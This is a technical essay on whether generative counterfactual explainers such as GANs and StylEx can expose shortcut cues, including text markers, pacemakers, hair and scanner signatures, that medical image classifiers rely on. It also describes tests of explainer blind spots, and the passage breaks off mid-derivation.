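In the pair of films with reported figures, putting the positive film's marker on the negative film raised the log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85. The log odds of a probability $P$ are $\log(P/(1-P))$, so a rise of this size would take a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. The opposite swap lowered the log odds on the positive film by 5.63.

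For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the output on the negative film more than the marker did, and none lowered the output on the positive film more. A similar test confirmed that the patient's position mattered. Moving the shoulders on a negative film to the top corners, where they tend to be on positive films, raised the log odds by 6.57. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

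These figures show that the classifier responded very strongly to the marker on those two films, but they do not give the average effect. The study also does not report how often the GAN changed a marker, so the share of markers it missed is unknown.

### Did the GAN alter most of the features?

DeGrave and colleagues concluded from the flipped verdicts that the GAN had altered the majority of the features that their classifiers used.

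There is a version of this conclusion that holds. Suppose the log odds are a sum of cues. On a typical positive film every cue counts toward COVID-19, and on a typical negative film every cue counts equally strongly against it. This is a reasonable picture of the COVID-19 data, where almost every difference between the sources pointed the same way. If the weights add up to $W$, a positive film scores $+W$. Converting cues with a combined weight of $A$ lowers the score by $2A$, so the verdict flips only if

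$$W - 2A < 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad A > \frac{W}{2}$$

A flip then means that the GAN converted more than half of the total weight, but a single feature can carry that much. If the marker has a weight of 10 and nine other cues have a weight of 1 each, the film scores 19. Converting only the marker lowers the score to −1 and flips the classification, even though the other nine features are unchanged. The marker swap suggests that markers did have a very large weight on some films.

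Even the conclusion about weight depends on the cues agreeing. If some cues on a positive film point toward "negative", its score starts closer to zero, so converting less than half of the weight can flip the classification. The calculation also includes changes too faint for a viewer to notice, so the visible changes may account for much less than half of the weight.

The flips are still better evidence than they would be from an explainer trained against the classifier, because the GAN was trained without the classifier and could not have learned to exploit its quirks. The GAN's pictures revealed several important shortcuts, but they do not rule out others. For instance, DeGrave and colleagues showed with separate networks that a patient's sex is easy to recognise on films from new hospitals. A COVID-19 classifier could use sex as a shortcut if more men than women tested positive, but the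 researchers do not describe changes in sex in the GAN's pictures.

### A generator that could not draw hair

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Two came from the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and two, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, were academic. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was a smaller version of the system that won a 2020 competition. The researchers used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. They trained one generator for each classifier on each collection, ten in all.

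Each generator receives a photograph and a target for the classifier's output, and makes a benign version and a malignant version of every photograph. Two dermatologists compared the versions and recorded every difference they could describe, without knowing which was benign and which was malignant, or which classifier was involved. The 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical photographs gave 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

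An erased cue is missing from both versions, so the dermatologists would have had no difference to record.

Hair was nearly missed in this way. The researchers started from a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, whose generator failed to reproduce hairs in their example images. They replaced its architecture with one similar to CycleGAN's, which preserved the hairs. Hair was then one of the ten differences that the dermatologists recorded most consistently across the classifiers in both collections. In dermoscopic images, more hair usually went with the benign version, but in clinical photographs it sometimes went with the malignant one. ModelDerm misclassified one melanoma as benign. In the version that it classified correctly, the skin had less hair, the lesion was lighter and there was more redness.

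Of the three audits, this one gives the most direct evidence that a generator's limits can hide a cue. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers compared the architectures on example images and did not repeat the whole audit with the old one. They also did not add or remove hair on real photographs to confirm its effect, since they had no reliable way to edit most of the features they found. Hair is also not purely a shortcut, because it can indicate where on the body a lesion is, which may be medically relevant.

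### When a change costs too much

A generator that can draw hair will still leave it in place if training penalises its removal too heavily. The generators in the dermatology audit were trained with a cycle term like CycleGAN's, which penalises changes that they cannot undo. The original method gave this term a weight of 100, compared with 1 for the term that rewards the intended classifier output. The researchers lowered the weight step by step until they could see the differences between the benign and malignant versions, and settled on 3.

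A rough calculation shows why the weight matters. Suppose hair covers 2% of an image and differs from the skin by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the generator removes the hair without leaving even a faint trace, it can't put the hair back in the right place. The average error per pixel is then $0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.006$, which adds 0.6 to the loss at a weight of 100 but only 0.018 at a weight of 3.

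Now suppose that removing the hair raises the predicted probability of melanoma from 0.80 to the target of 0.95. The classifier term is a KL divergence, and it falls by

$$0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.80} + 0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.20} \approx 0.09$$

The change is worth making at a weight of 3 but not at 100, where the generator has to satisfy the classifier with a change that is penalized less. The same applies to any detail specific to one patient, including text markers.

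The researchers chose a weight of 3 by eye, looking for visible changes and a close resemblance to the original. This helps viewers see what the generator changes, but it doesn't establish that the weight is low enough to reveal every cue.

### A fix for false positives that permits copying

Another change in the dermatology audit targeted false positives, in which the generator alters features that the classifier doesn't use. The original discriminator compared each generated image with real images that had the same classifier output, so the generator had to imitate everything typical of those images. To demonstrate the problem, DeGrave and colleagues put a red dot on every melanoma image in the generator's training data, although the classifier had learned from images without dots. The generator altered the dot when trained with the original type of discriminator, but not when trained with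 a new one that compared generated images with real images of all kinds.

The generator was right to leave this dot unchanged. But the researchers had removed the same pressure that exposed the markers in the COVID-19 audit. If the discriminator accepts images from either class, $p$ and $q$ are equal, and a copied marker gets a score of 0.5. Only the classifier term can then push the generator to alter the marker, and other changes may satisfy that term more easily. Adding dots to the classifier's training data as well would have tested for the opposite error, in which the generator leaves a marker unchanged even though the classifier uses it.

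The selection of images could also have hidden copied cues. The study kept a photograph only if the generators for all five classifiers produced versions on the correct sides of the decision threshold and neither dermatologist objected to visible flaws. In the clinical collection, 92 of 889 photographs passed. This screening makes the comparison between classifiers fairer, but it also discards cases where a generator failed to flip the prediction, which could point to a copied cue.

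### What the dermatologists did and did not find

The dermatologists had often recorded pinker skin around the lesion as a difference, in up to 42% of pairs for one classifier. To check this finding independently, the researchers shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed formula and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, the same directions as in the generated pictures. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output.

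The check worked well because a computer can change an image's colour without changing anything else. But the check could only test a cue already visible in the pictures.

The researchers acknowledge that the analysis gives limited information on "features that rarely appear in the examined images (e.g., patches)". They probably mean the coloured stickers that appear beside some lesions. Rulers and dark corners are also missing from the lists of the ten leading differences for each classifier, although the researchers name both as typical artifacts of dermoscopic images. This could be because the classifiers don't use them or because the generators never changed them, and the published lists are consistent with both explanations.

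When the researchers retrained some of their generators, the new ones varied the same features as before. This makes the positive findings more reliable, but it does not settle whether the generators miss other features, because generators with the same architecture, data and loss could have the same omissions.

### Pacemakers that the generator should keep

Singla and colleagues set out to prevent a generator from losing small objects. They had noticed that a GAN with an encoder may ignore uncommon details, and they worried that a missing pacemaker would make an explanation seem to show a different patient. Their explainer therefore uses a reconstruction loss with two parts:

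$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i \in S_j} |x_i - x'_i| \;+\; D_{KL}\big(O(x)\,\|\,O(x')\big)$$

The first part averages the error separately over each region $S_j$, such as the heart or the lungs, so that large regions do not outweigh small ones. In the second part, $O$ is the output of a network that detects foreign objects. This part grows if the network detects a pacemaker in the original but not in the reconstruction.

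To measure the benefit, the researchers took films on which the detector had found an object and counted how often it found the object again in the explanation.

| Reconstruction loss | Pacemakers found again | Other hardware found again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | not reported |
| Plain pixel difference | 40% | 32% |
| Regions and object detector | 52% | 63% |

The new loss helped, but the detector still missed almost half of the pacemakers. Singla and colleagues suggest that the detector's 80% accuracy may explain this, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason. If the detector found 80% of perfectly preserved pacemakers, a detection rate of 52% would mean that only about 65% had been preserved.

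### If the classifier uses the pacemaker

Preserving devices makes sense if they have nothing to do with the classifier's decision. If the classifier uses them as a shortcut, the loss makes the generator copy a cue it would otherwise have erased. The loss applies only to reconstructions of the original film, so it doesn't directly penalize removing a pacemaker. But one of those reconstructions starts from the altered film, and the generator can hardly restore a pacemaker that is no longer there, so the loss favors keeping it.

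The explanation may then misrepresent the cues that it does show. Take a hypothetical classifier for an enlarged heart. Radiologists often use the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, and consider a value above 0.5 abnormal. Suppose the classifier's log odds are

$$40 \times (\text{ratio} - 0.5) + 2 \times \text{pacemaker}$$

where the last term is 1 for a film with a pacemaker and 0 otherwise. Without a pacemaker, the verdict flips when the ratio falls below 0.5. With a pacemaker that the generator preserves, the ratio has to fall below 0.45. Every picture shows a shrinking heart, and a viewer might conclude that the classifier is just a little strict. Only a comparison between patients with and without pacemakers would reveal that the threshold had moved.

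Singla and colleagues checked whether their classifier used pacemakers. They took 300 X-rays that showed a pacemaker and that the classifier had labeled as an enlarged heart, covered each pacemaker using the surrounding parts of the image, and ran the classifier again. The predicted probability changed by 0.03 on average, and they concluded that pacemakers did not influence the classifier.

This is the right kind of test because it doesn't depend on the explainer. However, the average change in probability can be small despite a real effect when the classifier is very confident. In the hypothetical classifier, removing the pacemaker divides the odds by about seven. This would lower one film's probability from 0.995 to 0.964, a change of only 0.03, but another's from 0.90 to 0.55. The change in log odds would have been more informative. The test also covered only one of the three diseases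 in the study.

Pacemakers are a plausible shortcut. The explainer that Atad and colleagues built added a pacemaker to an X-ray when changing the image to make the classifier predict an enlarged heart. That was a different classifier, so the two results don't conflict. But an explainer that had learned to leave devices unchanged would have been less likely to add one.

### Signs of another cue

Measurements by Singla and colleagues suggest that their heart classifier used something besides the width of the heart. They compared real films that were clearly classified as positive or negative with generated films that were classified just as clearly.

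| Films | Average cardiothoracic ratio |
|---|---|
| Real, positive | 0.56 |
| Generated, positive | 0.50 |
| Real, negative | 0.46 |
| Generated, negative | 0.42 |

The hearts changed in the expected direction, and the researchers took this as evidence that the classifier relies on clinically relevant features. But the generated positives had much narrower hearts than the real positives, even though the classifier's confidence was similar for both. Some other change must also have raised its confidence in the generated positives, unless the software that measures the hearts works differently on generated films.

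The 12 radiology residents in the study gave 72 responses about the new explainer, 17 of which mentioned changes in density, contrast or other properties unrelated to an enlarged heart. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that these could be shortcuts and call for a closer analysis.

The residents rated this explainer as the most helpful, but such ratings are a weak test of whether an explainer misses cues. Before the residents saw any explanation, 23 of their responses tied their understanding to the classifier being right or to the assumption that it reasoned as they did. Someone who assumes that the classifier measures the heart will find a picture of a shrinking heart convincing, whatever other cues the classifier uses.

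### Scanner and hospital signatures

No published audit appears to have tested whether a GAN explainer can reveal a scanner's or hospital's signature that a disease classifier relies on, so there are no figures for how often such signatures go unnoticed. The nearest findings are the altered film edges in the COVID-19 audit and the colour balance in the dermatology audit, which the researchers attribute to differences in how the images were taken or processed. Both cues cover large areas, so they are much easier for a GAN to generate than a scanner's grain.

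GANs trained on images from two sources can reproduce at least some of the finer signatures of each. Marcadent, Hofmeister and colleagues used a CycleGAN to translate the texture of chest X-rays from one manufacturer's style to another's (*Generative adversarial networks improve the reproducibility and discriminative power of radiomics features*, 2020). Numerical measures of texture then varied less between manufacturers. Mabu, Miyake and colleagues converted chest CT images from one hospital's style to another's, and added a classification loss because an ordinary CycleGAN does not account for which disease an image shows.

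Both projects aimed to remove the differences between sources, not to find out whether a classifier exploited them. Researchers could use the same GANs for an audit by running a disease classifier on each image before and after translation. A change in the output would not by itself prove that the classifier uses those differences, because a CycleGAN can also disturb texture that it should leave alone, as it did in the CT scans of Kalantar and colleagues. The audit would also need images that pass through the GAN without changing manufacturer, to measure how much of the effect comes from the GAN.

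## Training the generator to keep what the classifier uses

An ordinary GAN can lose a cue because it is trained without information about which details the classifier uses. The most direct solution is to include the classifier in the training, as *Explaining in Style* did in 2021 with StylEx, which builds on StyleGAN2.

### How StylEx trains its generator

StylEx trains an encoder $E$, a generator $G$ and a discriminator together, while the classifier $C$ stays fixed. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a latent code. The generator receives this code together with $C(x)$, the classifier's output on the same image, and redraws the image from both:

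$$x' = G(E(x),\, C(x))$$

Training minimises the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual adversarial loss, which trains the generator against the discriminator, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is a standard StyleGAN2 penalty that keeps the latent space smooth. The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ measures how much the redrawn image differs from the original in its pixels, its latent code, and the features that a pretrained network extracts. The new term is the classifier loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$, which is zero when the classifier gives the same output on both images and grows as the outputs diverge.

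This term can make a small marker very important. Take the classifier from the example with opacity, heart size and marker, and treat its score as log odds. A film with nearly clear lungs and a marker scores 2.5, which is a probability of 0.924. Without the marker it scores −1.5, or 0.182. Erasing the marker therefore adds

$$0.182\log\frac{0.182}{0.924} + 0.818\log\frac{0.818}{0.076} \approx 1.65$$

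to the classifier loss. By contrast, erasing a 25-pixel letter added only 0.006 to the average pixel error in the earlier example. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), who replicated StylEx in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, list a weight of 1 for both terms in the original system. At those weights, the classifier loss makes the erasure about 270 times as costly as the pixel error does.

The linear generator $G(z) = Az$ shows how this can extend the range. When an explainer searches over codes, $w_\perp$, the part of the classifier's weights that the generator cannot draw, drops out of the gradient. But training changes $A$ itself, and the gradient of the score with respect to $A$ is

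$$\nabla_A\,(w \cdot Az) = w z^\top = (w_\parallel + w_\perp)\, z^\top$$

which contains $w_\perp$. A training step on the classifier loss adds a multiple of $w$ to the columns of $A$, so the generator begins to draw patterns that were previously outside its range.

### The search over style coordinates

StyleGAN2 converts its input into several thousand style coordinates, many of which control a single property of the picture, such as the size of a cat's pupils. To find the ones that matter, StylEx uses a search called AttFind. For a target class $y$, AttFind takes images that the classifier assigns to a different class, moves each coordinate $s$ up and down by a fixed amount, and records the change in the classifier's raw score for $y$:

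$$\Delta[x, s, d] = C_y(\tilde x) - C_y(x)$$

where $d$ is the direction of the move and $\tilde x$ is the altered image. It keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect, then repeats the search on the images where that effect was small.

AttFind can miss a cue that the generator reproduces correctly. It discards any coordinate that raises the average score whether it is increased or decreased, because the effect is inconsistent. Suppose a classifier gives both very dark and very pale X-rays a higher "abnormal" score. Moving an exposure coordinate either way could then raise that score, and AttFind would discard the coordinate even though the classifier uses exposure.

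A cue can also depend on several coordinates at once. If a marker appears only when three coordinates rise together, changing one alone has no effect. StylEx can combine coordinates to explain a single image, but it adds them one at a time, choosing the most influential at each step, so its selection rule doesn't favor any of the three.

### Retinas, leaves and faces

The researchers tested whether guidance helps by training StylEx with and without the classifier. For the version without it, they removed the classifier loss and the input $C(x)$. They then changed up to ten coordinates for each of 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's decision flipped.

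| Classifier | Flip rate without guidance | Flip rate with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Retinas (diabetic macular edema or not) | 0% | 100% |
| Leaves (sick or healthy) | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Wild cats (species) | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Faces (perceived age) | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Faces (perceived gender) | 82.7% | 83.2% |

For diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the central retina, the generator trained without guidance produced only retinas that the classifier classified as healthy, so no change of coordinates could flip a decision. Guidance fixed this extreme case of mode dropping. The leading attributes for retinas and leaves also matched known signs of disease.

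This training gave almost no improvement on faces. For perceived gender, the difference was five images in 1,000, which could easily be chance. These classifiers tend to use large, common cues. For perceived age, the top attributes included glasses, eyebrow thickness and hair colour, and an ordinary face generator has to draw all of these to fool its discriminator. Signs of disease in a retina are subtler and cover less of the picture, so a generator can omit them and still produce convincing images.

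Most of the improvement on faces came from AttFind. An older method of choosing coordinates, applied to an ordinary StyleGAN2, flipped only 14.3% of decisions on perceived gender. AttFind raised this to 82.7% with a generator still trained without the classifier.

For cats and dogs, the share of flipped decisions rose only to 25% because the two animals differ in so many ways that ten coordinates are too few. With 40 coordinates, StylEx flipped 94% of the decisions.

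A generator may need to draw only some of the classifier's cues to change its decision, so a high flip rate does not show that it can draw all of them. This applies to the guided retinal generator's 100% flip rate as well as to the rates of the unguided face generators.

The researchers removed the classifier loss and the extra input together, so the experiment also cannot separate their effects. Van de Geijn and colleagues wanted to repeat the comparison but ran out of time. Using the original trained model, they confirmed that AttFind finds the published attributes for perceived age. When they trained their own models on small images of handwritten digits, training was volatile and sometimes got stuck. One run that converged used a classifier that always output "8", so it effectively had no guidance. A second replication under the same title trained small models on three datasets and supported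 the original claims, although its images were much poorer. It also found that image quality fell as more attributes changed.

### Equal scores, different cues

The classifier loss compares outputs, but two images can have the same output for different reasons. The classifier in the earlier example gives 0 to 3 points for cloudy lungs and 2 points for a letter, so a film with slightly cloudy lungs and the letter scores 1 + 2 = 3. If the generator redraws the film with very cloudy lungs and no letter, the reconstruction scores 3 + 0 = 3, and the classifier loss is zero even though the letter is missing.

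The reconstruction loss discourages this substitution because lungs cover many pixels, but it penalises faint noise less. In the earlier example with a 1,024 × 1,024 film, changing every pixel by one grey level moved the score by 4.1, slightly more than the marker's 4 points, and added only 0.004 to the average pixel error. A generator could therefore leave out the marker, add an invisible pattern and satisfy the classifier loss almost perfectly.

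The linear example makes this outcome plausible. There, a training step on the classifier loss adds the classifier's weights to the generator's patterns, but those weights may not look like a marker. For a real classifier, the corresponding gradient often looks like the scattered noise of an adversarial attack.

A generator with enough capacity and perfect training would still draw the real marker, because doing so reduces both the classifier loss and the reconstruction loss, while noise reduces the classifier loss and slightly increases the reconstruction loss. But once noise has brought the classifier loss close to zero, only the small reconstruction loss pushes the generator toward the marker, just as it would without guidance.

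The input $C(x)$ gives the generator another way to reduce the loss without preserving the original cue. If the encoder fails to record a marker, the generator still receives the film's score of 0.92 and can learn to draw whatever reliably produces that score, for instance by making the lungs a little cloudier on every high-scoring film. The researchers included this input to encourage style coordinates that affect the classifier, and it may well do so, but it also means that a matching output doesn't prove that the code contains the original cue.

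The loss is weakest when the classifier is very confident. Suppose other cues give a film a score of 6 and the marker raises it to 10. Without the marker, the probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.9975, and the classifier loss rises by only 0.007, compared with 1.65 for the film with nearly clear lungs, although the marker contributes 4 points in both cases. Confounded data can easily make the classifier this confident, because many differences between the sources favor the same classification.

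Comparing more outputs makes it harder for the generator to substitute one cue for another. A classifier with two classes gives one independent number per image, but one for 200 bird species gives 199, and a substitute has to match all of them. Comparing the classifier's internal activity would be stricter still, since a marker and a cloudy lung may affect different parts of the network even if they add the same amount to the score. Neither change would completely prevent the generator from substituting noise, because noise can imitate internal activity too.

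### Eyeliner and dark X-rays

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) applied StylEx to eight classifiers and three kinds of image. They filtered the style coordinates automatically and showed some of the remaining attributes to a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists.

| Images | Prediction | AUC | Attributes after filtering | Reviewed in detail |
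|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer eye | Cataract | 0.873 | 4 | 2 |
| Outer eye | Poor blood sugar control | 0.702 | 3 | 2 |
| Outer eye | Low hemoglobin | 0.791 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.778 | 4 | 1 |
| Retina | Smoking | 0.708 | 3 | 1 |
| Retina | Sex | 0.939 | 6 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormality | 0.969 | 8 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray | Race | 0.961 | 9 | 3 |

StylEx recovered several signs doctors already knew, such as the spokes of a cataract and an enlarged left ventricle on abnormal chest X-rays. It also revealed likely shortcuts. For example, thicker, denser eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low hemoglobin and was also associated with a higher predicted probability of being female. Low hemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using makeup as a sign of sex.

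Darker chest X-rays were more likely to be classified as abnormal. (The paper's abstract calls this underexposure, but the results describe overexposed films.) The panel's main hypothesis was that very sick patients often have their X-rays taken in bed with portable machines, whose exposure varies more. The race classifier responded to the position of the collarbones, which also depends on how the technician takes the X-ray. In an article for Google, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) report checking that the mix of bedside and standing X-rays differed by race in the direction that would explain this.

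The eyeliner result is the best evidence that a guided generator can expose a small shortcut. Eyeliner is a thin line with no medical connection to hemoglobin, yet StylEx generated it and ranked it among the leading attributes. But the study reports no comparison with an unguided generator, so the classifier loss may not have been necessary. Eyeliner may be common enough in these photographs for an ordinary GAN to learn it.

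Lang and colleagues describe 15 attributes in the paper and its supplementary tables, and none is a text marker or a scanner's pattern. The closest is exposure. The panel noted that digital X-rays tend to be more overexposed than older film, so this attribute could partly reflect the equipment. A separate data file contains descriptions of the full set of attributes.

A text marker would have been a plausible shortcut for the abnormality classifier. The classifier's training films came from hospitals in India and from the NIH collection, which contained unusually many abnormal films. If the two sources used different markers, the marker would have helped predict the label. The classifier may have ignored the marker, the generator may have failed to draw it, or the marker may be among the five attributes that passed the filter but did not get a detailed review.

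The filtering makes an attribute's absence hard to interpret. Of the 5,952 style coordinates, the researchers discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes. They moved each of the others by four standard deviations in both directions on 1,000 images, and kept those that changed the prediction by more than 0.15 on enough images, usually about 10% in both classes or 20% in one. They adjusted this threshold by hand to leave roughly ten attributes per classifier. If markers appear on 2% of the films in each class, a coordinate that only removes markers could not pass, and would have to add them to other films as well.

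An expert then chose attributes for the panel, partly by how clearly visible they were and whether the change looked physiologically plausible. These criteria would exclude invisible noise and could exclude a printed letter as physiologically implausible, although the expert evidently did not apply the plausibility criterion strictly, since they accepted eyeliner.

One change in this study could make substitution harder. Seven of the eight classifiers also predicted age, sex or both, and the classifier loss compared all their outputs, so a substitute for a lost cue would have to leave those extra predictions unchanged too. According to the text, guidance also encourages similar activity inside the classifier, but the loss formula in the supplement compares only outputs.

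Lang and colleagues state several limits of StylEx. It generates hypotheses and does not establish causes. Some changes were visible, but the experts could not describe or explain them. StylEx works best on standardised images and can struggle with images such as ordinary photographs of skin, where background and camera angle vary. It may also fail to explain why a classifier gave a particular output on a particular image.

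Each generator took eight days to train on four of Google's specialised chips. A hospital that finds a shortcut and retrains its classifier also needs to train a new generator to explain the new classifier. The main criticisms of StylEx in *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) include this training requirement and the small number of attributes StylEx finds, which may leave out others that significantly affect the classifier.

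### Exaggerated attributes

Guidance can also change things it should leave alone. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (2024), Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues studied a model that alters one attribute of a chest X-ray, such as the patient's sex or whether there is fluid around the lungs. The model was a variational autoencoder, not a GAN, but its training used similar guidance. After ordinary training, it often failed to make the requested change, so the researchers trained it again, using fixed predictors of race, sex and disease to correct this.

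The researchers then measured how well predictors trained on real films recognised each attribute in the altered ones. These are the AUCs when the model changed only the disease:

| Films | Race | Sex | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.938 | 0.996 | 0.942 |
| Altered, no guidance | 0.937 | 0.992 | 0.706 |
| Altered, guided by hard labels | 0.973 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
| Altered, guided by soft labels | 0.938 | 0.996 | 0.981 |

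Guidance by hard labels made the disease much easier to recognise, as intended. It also made race easier to recognise than in real films, although the model was supposed to leave race unchanged. When the model altered sex instead, the AUC for disease rose from 0.942 to 0.978. The researchers call this attribute amplification.

A hard label is either 0 or 1. Suppose a patient has a little fluid around the lungs and the predictor gives a probability of 0.65. If the generator changes the patient's sex, training with hard labels pushes the probability of fluid toward 1, so the altered film shows more fluid than the original. Soft labels fix this by using the predictor's own output on the real film, 0.65, as the target for every attribute that should stay the same. With soft labels, changing the sex raised the AUC for disease only to 0.945.

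StylEx already has this safeguard, because its classifier loss compares the classifier's output on the reconstruction with its output on the real image. Soft labels still allow the generator to substitute one cue for another, because they only require the outputs to match.

In another experiment, Xia and colleagues trained new predictors entirely on altered films and tested them on real ones. With soft labels, predictors trained on real films recognised the intended sex in the altered films with an AUC of 0.997. But a new predictor trained on those altered films reached only 0.900 on real films, compared with 0.996 for one trained on real films. The altered films evidently contained enough for the existing predictor to recognise the intended sex, but not everything that distinguishes the sexes in real X-rays. Part of the gap could also be due to the new predictor learning to rely on artifacts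 in the altered films.

The loss was at most 0.020 for attributes that the model was supposed to leave unchanged. This is encouraging for StylEx, whose classifier loss is also meant to preserve what an image already contains. However, race, sex and fluid can affect large parts of an X-ray, and a small letter may be harder to preserve.

Amplification can mislead someone looking for shortcuts. If an explainer changes the disease and also strengthens features associated with race, the viewer may conclude that the classifier uses race. Correlations in the data can have a similar effect without hard labels. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that the diffusion explainer ACE put dark patches on some women's chins when making young faces look old, because beards and age are correlated in photographs of men.

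Later work has tried to limit changes to the intended part of the image. Xia, Sinclair and colleagues (2025), in *Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis*, found that guidance from a predictor could alter the whole image when the aim was to change one structure. They instead used measurements from a segmentation network, such as the area of the left lung, as the target. A follow-up, *Positional Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Spatially Localized Image Synthesis* (2026), measures separate regions within each structure so the model can change just one of them.

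Diffusion models can amplify attributes even without a separate predictor. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, trace this to a common setting, the guidance weight $\omega$, which strengthens every attribute in a request at once. If the request is "male, no fluid" and only the sex is new, a high weight also makes the lungs look healthier. Their method divides the attributes into groups and gives each group its own weight:

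$$p^{\omega}(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\prod_m p\big(a^{(m)} \mid x\big)^{\omega_m}$$

Here $a^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th group of attributes. The user can strengthen the sex attribute and leave the disease attribute alone, without retraining the model. But the model needs labels for every attribute, and someone has to decide in advance which ones to keep fixed. An unlabelled text marker has no weight of its own, so this method can neither preserve nor reveal it.

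## How to test whether an explanation could have shown a cue

If an explainer never changes the text marker on a set of X-rays, either the classifier ignores the marker or the explainer cannot show it. The pictures look the same in both cases. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes a similar uncertainty about the changes that do appear, which may come from the classifier, from what the generator has learned about realistic images, or from artifacts of the search. Four tests can help distinguish between these possibilities.

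| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction gap | Redrawing an image changes something that affects the classifier | Which cue changed, or whether the explainer ever edits the cues that survive |
| Residual classifier | Redrawing an image loses information about its label | Whether the classifier under study uses that information |
| Planted cue | The explainer can, or cannot, reveal one known cue | Whether it would reveal a different cue |
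| Direct intervention on real images | The classifier responds to a particular cue | Whether it also uses cues that nobody thought of testing |

### The reconstruction gap

The auditor redraws each real image $x$ without editing it and compares the classifier's two scores:

$$\Delta(x) = f(x) - f(G(E(x)))$$

The auditor can run this test without labels or a particular cue in mind. As in the pacemaker test, log odds are more informative than probabilities. The auditor should also look at individual films, since gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the average. If the generator erases one style of marker that adds 2 points to the scores of half the films and another that subtracts 2 points from the rest, the average gap is zero.

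A small gap does not prove that the explainer can show every cue, because a copied cue leaves no gap. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a diffusion explainer that edits a compact representation of the image and separately stores the exact noise needed to rebuild everything else. The unedited reconstruction matches the original by design, so the gap is zero for any classifier. But the stored noise carries whatever the representation leaves out, such as texture, so a scanner's grain could remain in every counterfactual image as a copied cue.

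The classifier's scores on a film and its reconstruction can differ widely even when the generator has kept every cue. This can happen if the generator leaves a faint checkerboard on every image and the classifier responds to it. The auditor can check for this by comparing films with and without the suspected cue, because such an artifact shifts the scores of both groups by about the same amount. The auditor can also paste the original corner of a film, including the marker, back into the reconstruction. If the score returns to its original value, the loss was in that corner.

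Classifier-guided training makes the gap harder to interpret. StylEx trains its generator to reduce a classifier loss that measures this gap, so a small value shows only that training worked, and the generator may have achieved it with invisible noise. A second classifier, trained on the same data from a different random start, is a fairer check because noise tailored to the first is less likely to affect it, though the second classifier may use somewhat different cues.

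### A classifier trained on the residual

The residual is the original minus its reconstruction, $x - G(E(x))$. An auditor can train a new network to predict the diagnosis from residuals alone and test it on new patients. An AUC clearly above 0.5 means the generator loses information related to the diagnosis.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, effectively ran this test for a linear generator. The best linear reconstruction keeps the directions in which the pixels vary most and leaves those in which they vary least in the residual. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, one network saw only the high-variance directions, with 90% of the pixel variance, and reached 45% accuracy, while another saw only low-variance directions, with 20% of the variance, and reached 55%. The two sets of directions overlap a little.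 For pictures without a background, the residual was no more informative than the reconstruction.

Pixel error is a poor substitute for this test. In the same study's experiments on ten ImageNet classes, autoencoders with equal reconstruction error produced features whose classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also showed directly that a reconstruction can remove an invisible shortcut. In *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, they used photographs with deliberately added faint patterns that predict the label, typically changing no pixel by more than 8 grey levels out of 255. Networks trained on such photographs often do little better than guessing on clean ones, because they learn the pattern instead of the object. The researchers passed the photographs through a variational autoencoder with a limit on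 how much information its code may hold, then trained networks on the reconstructions. Tightening the limit removed more of the pattern and raised accuracy on clean photographs, until it also removed too many useful features. Their full method, which uses autoencoders in two stages, reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Their explanation is bad news for anyone looking for shortcuts. Suppose that one number in the code averages $+\delta$ for one class and $-\delta$ for the other, with a spread of $\sigma$ within each class, and let $\rho = \delta/\sigma$. A variational autoencoder pays a penalty for every number whose distribution departs from a standard Gaussian. After rescaling, that departure, measured as a KL divergence, satisfies

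$$\tfrac12\ln(1+\rho^2) - \ln 2 \;\le\; KL \;\le\; \tfrac12\ln(1+\rho^2)$$

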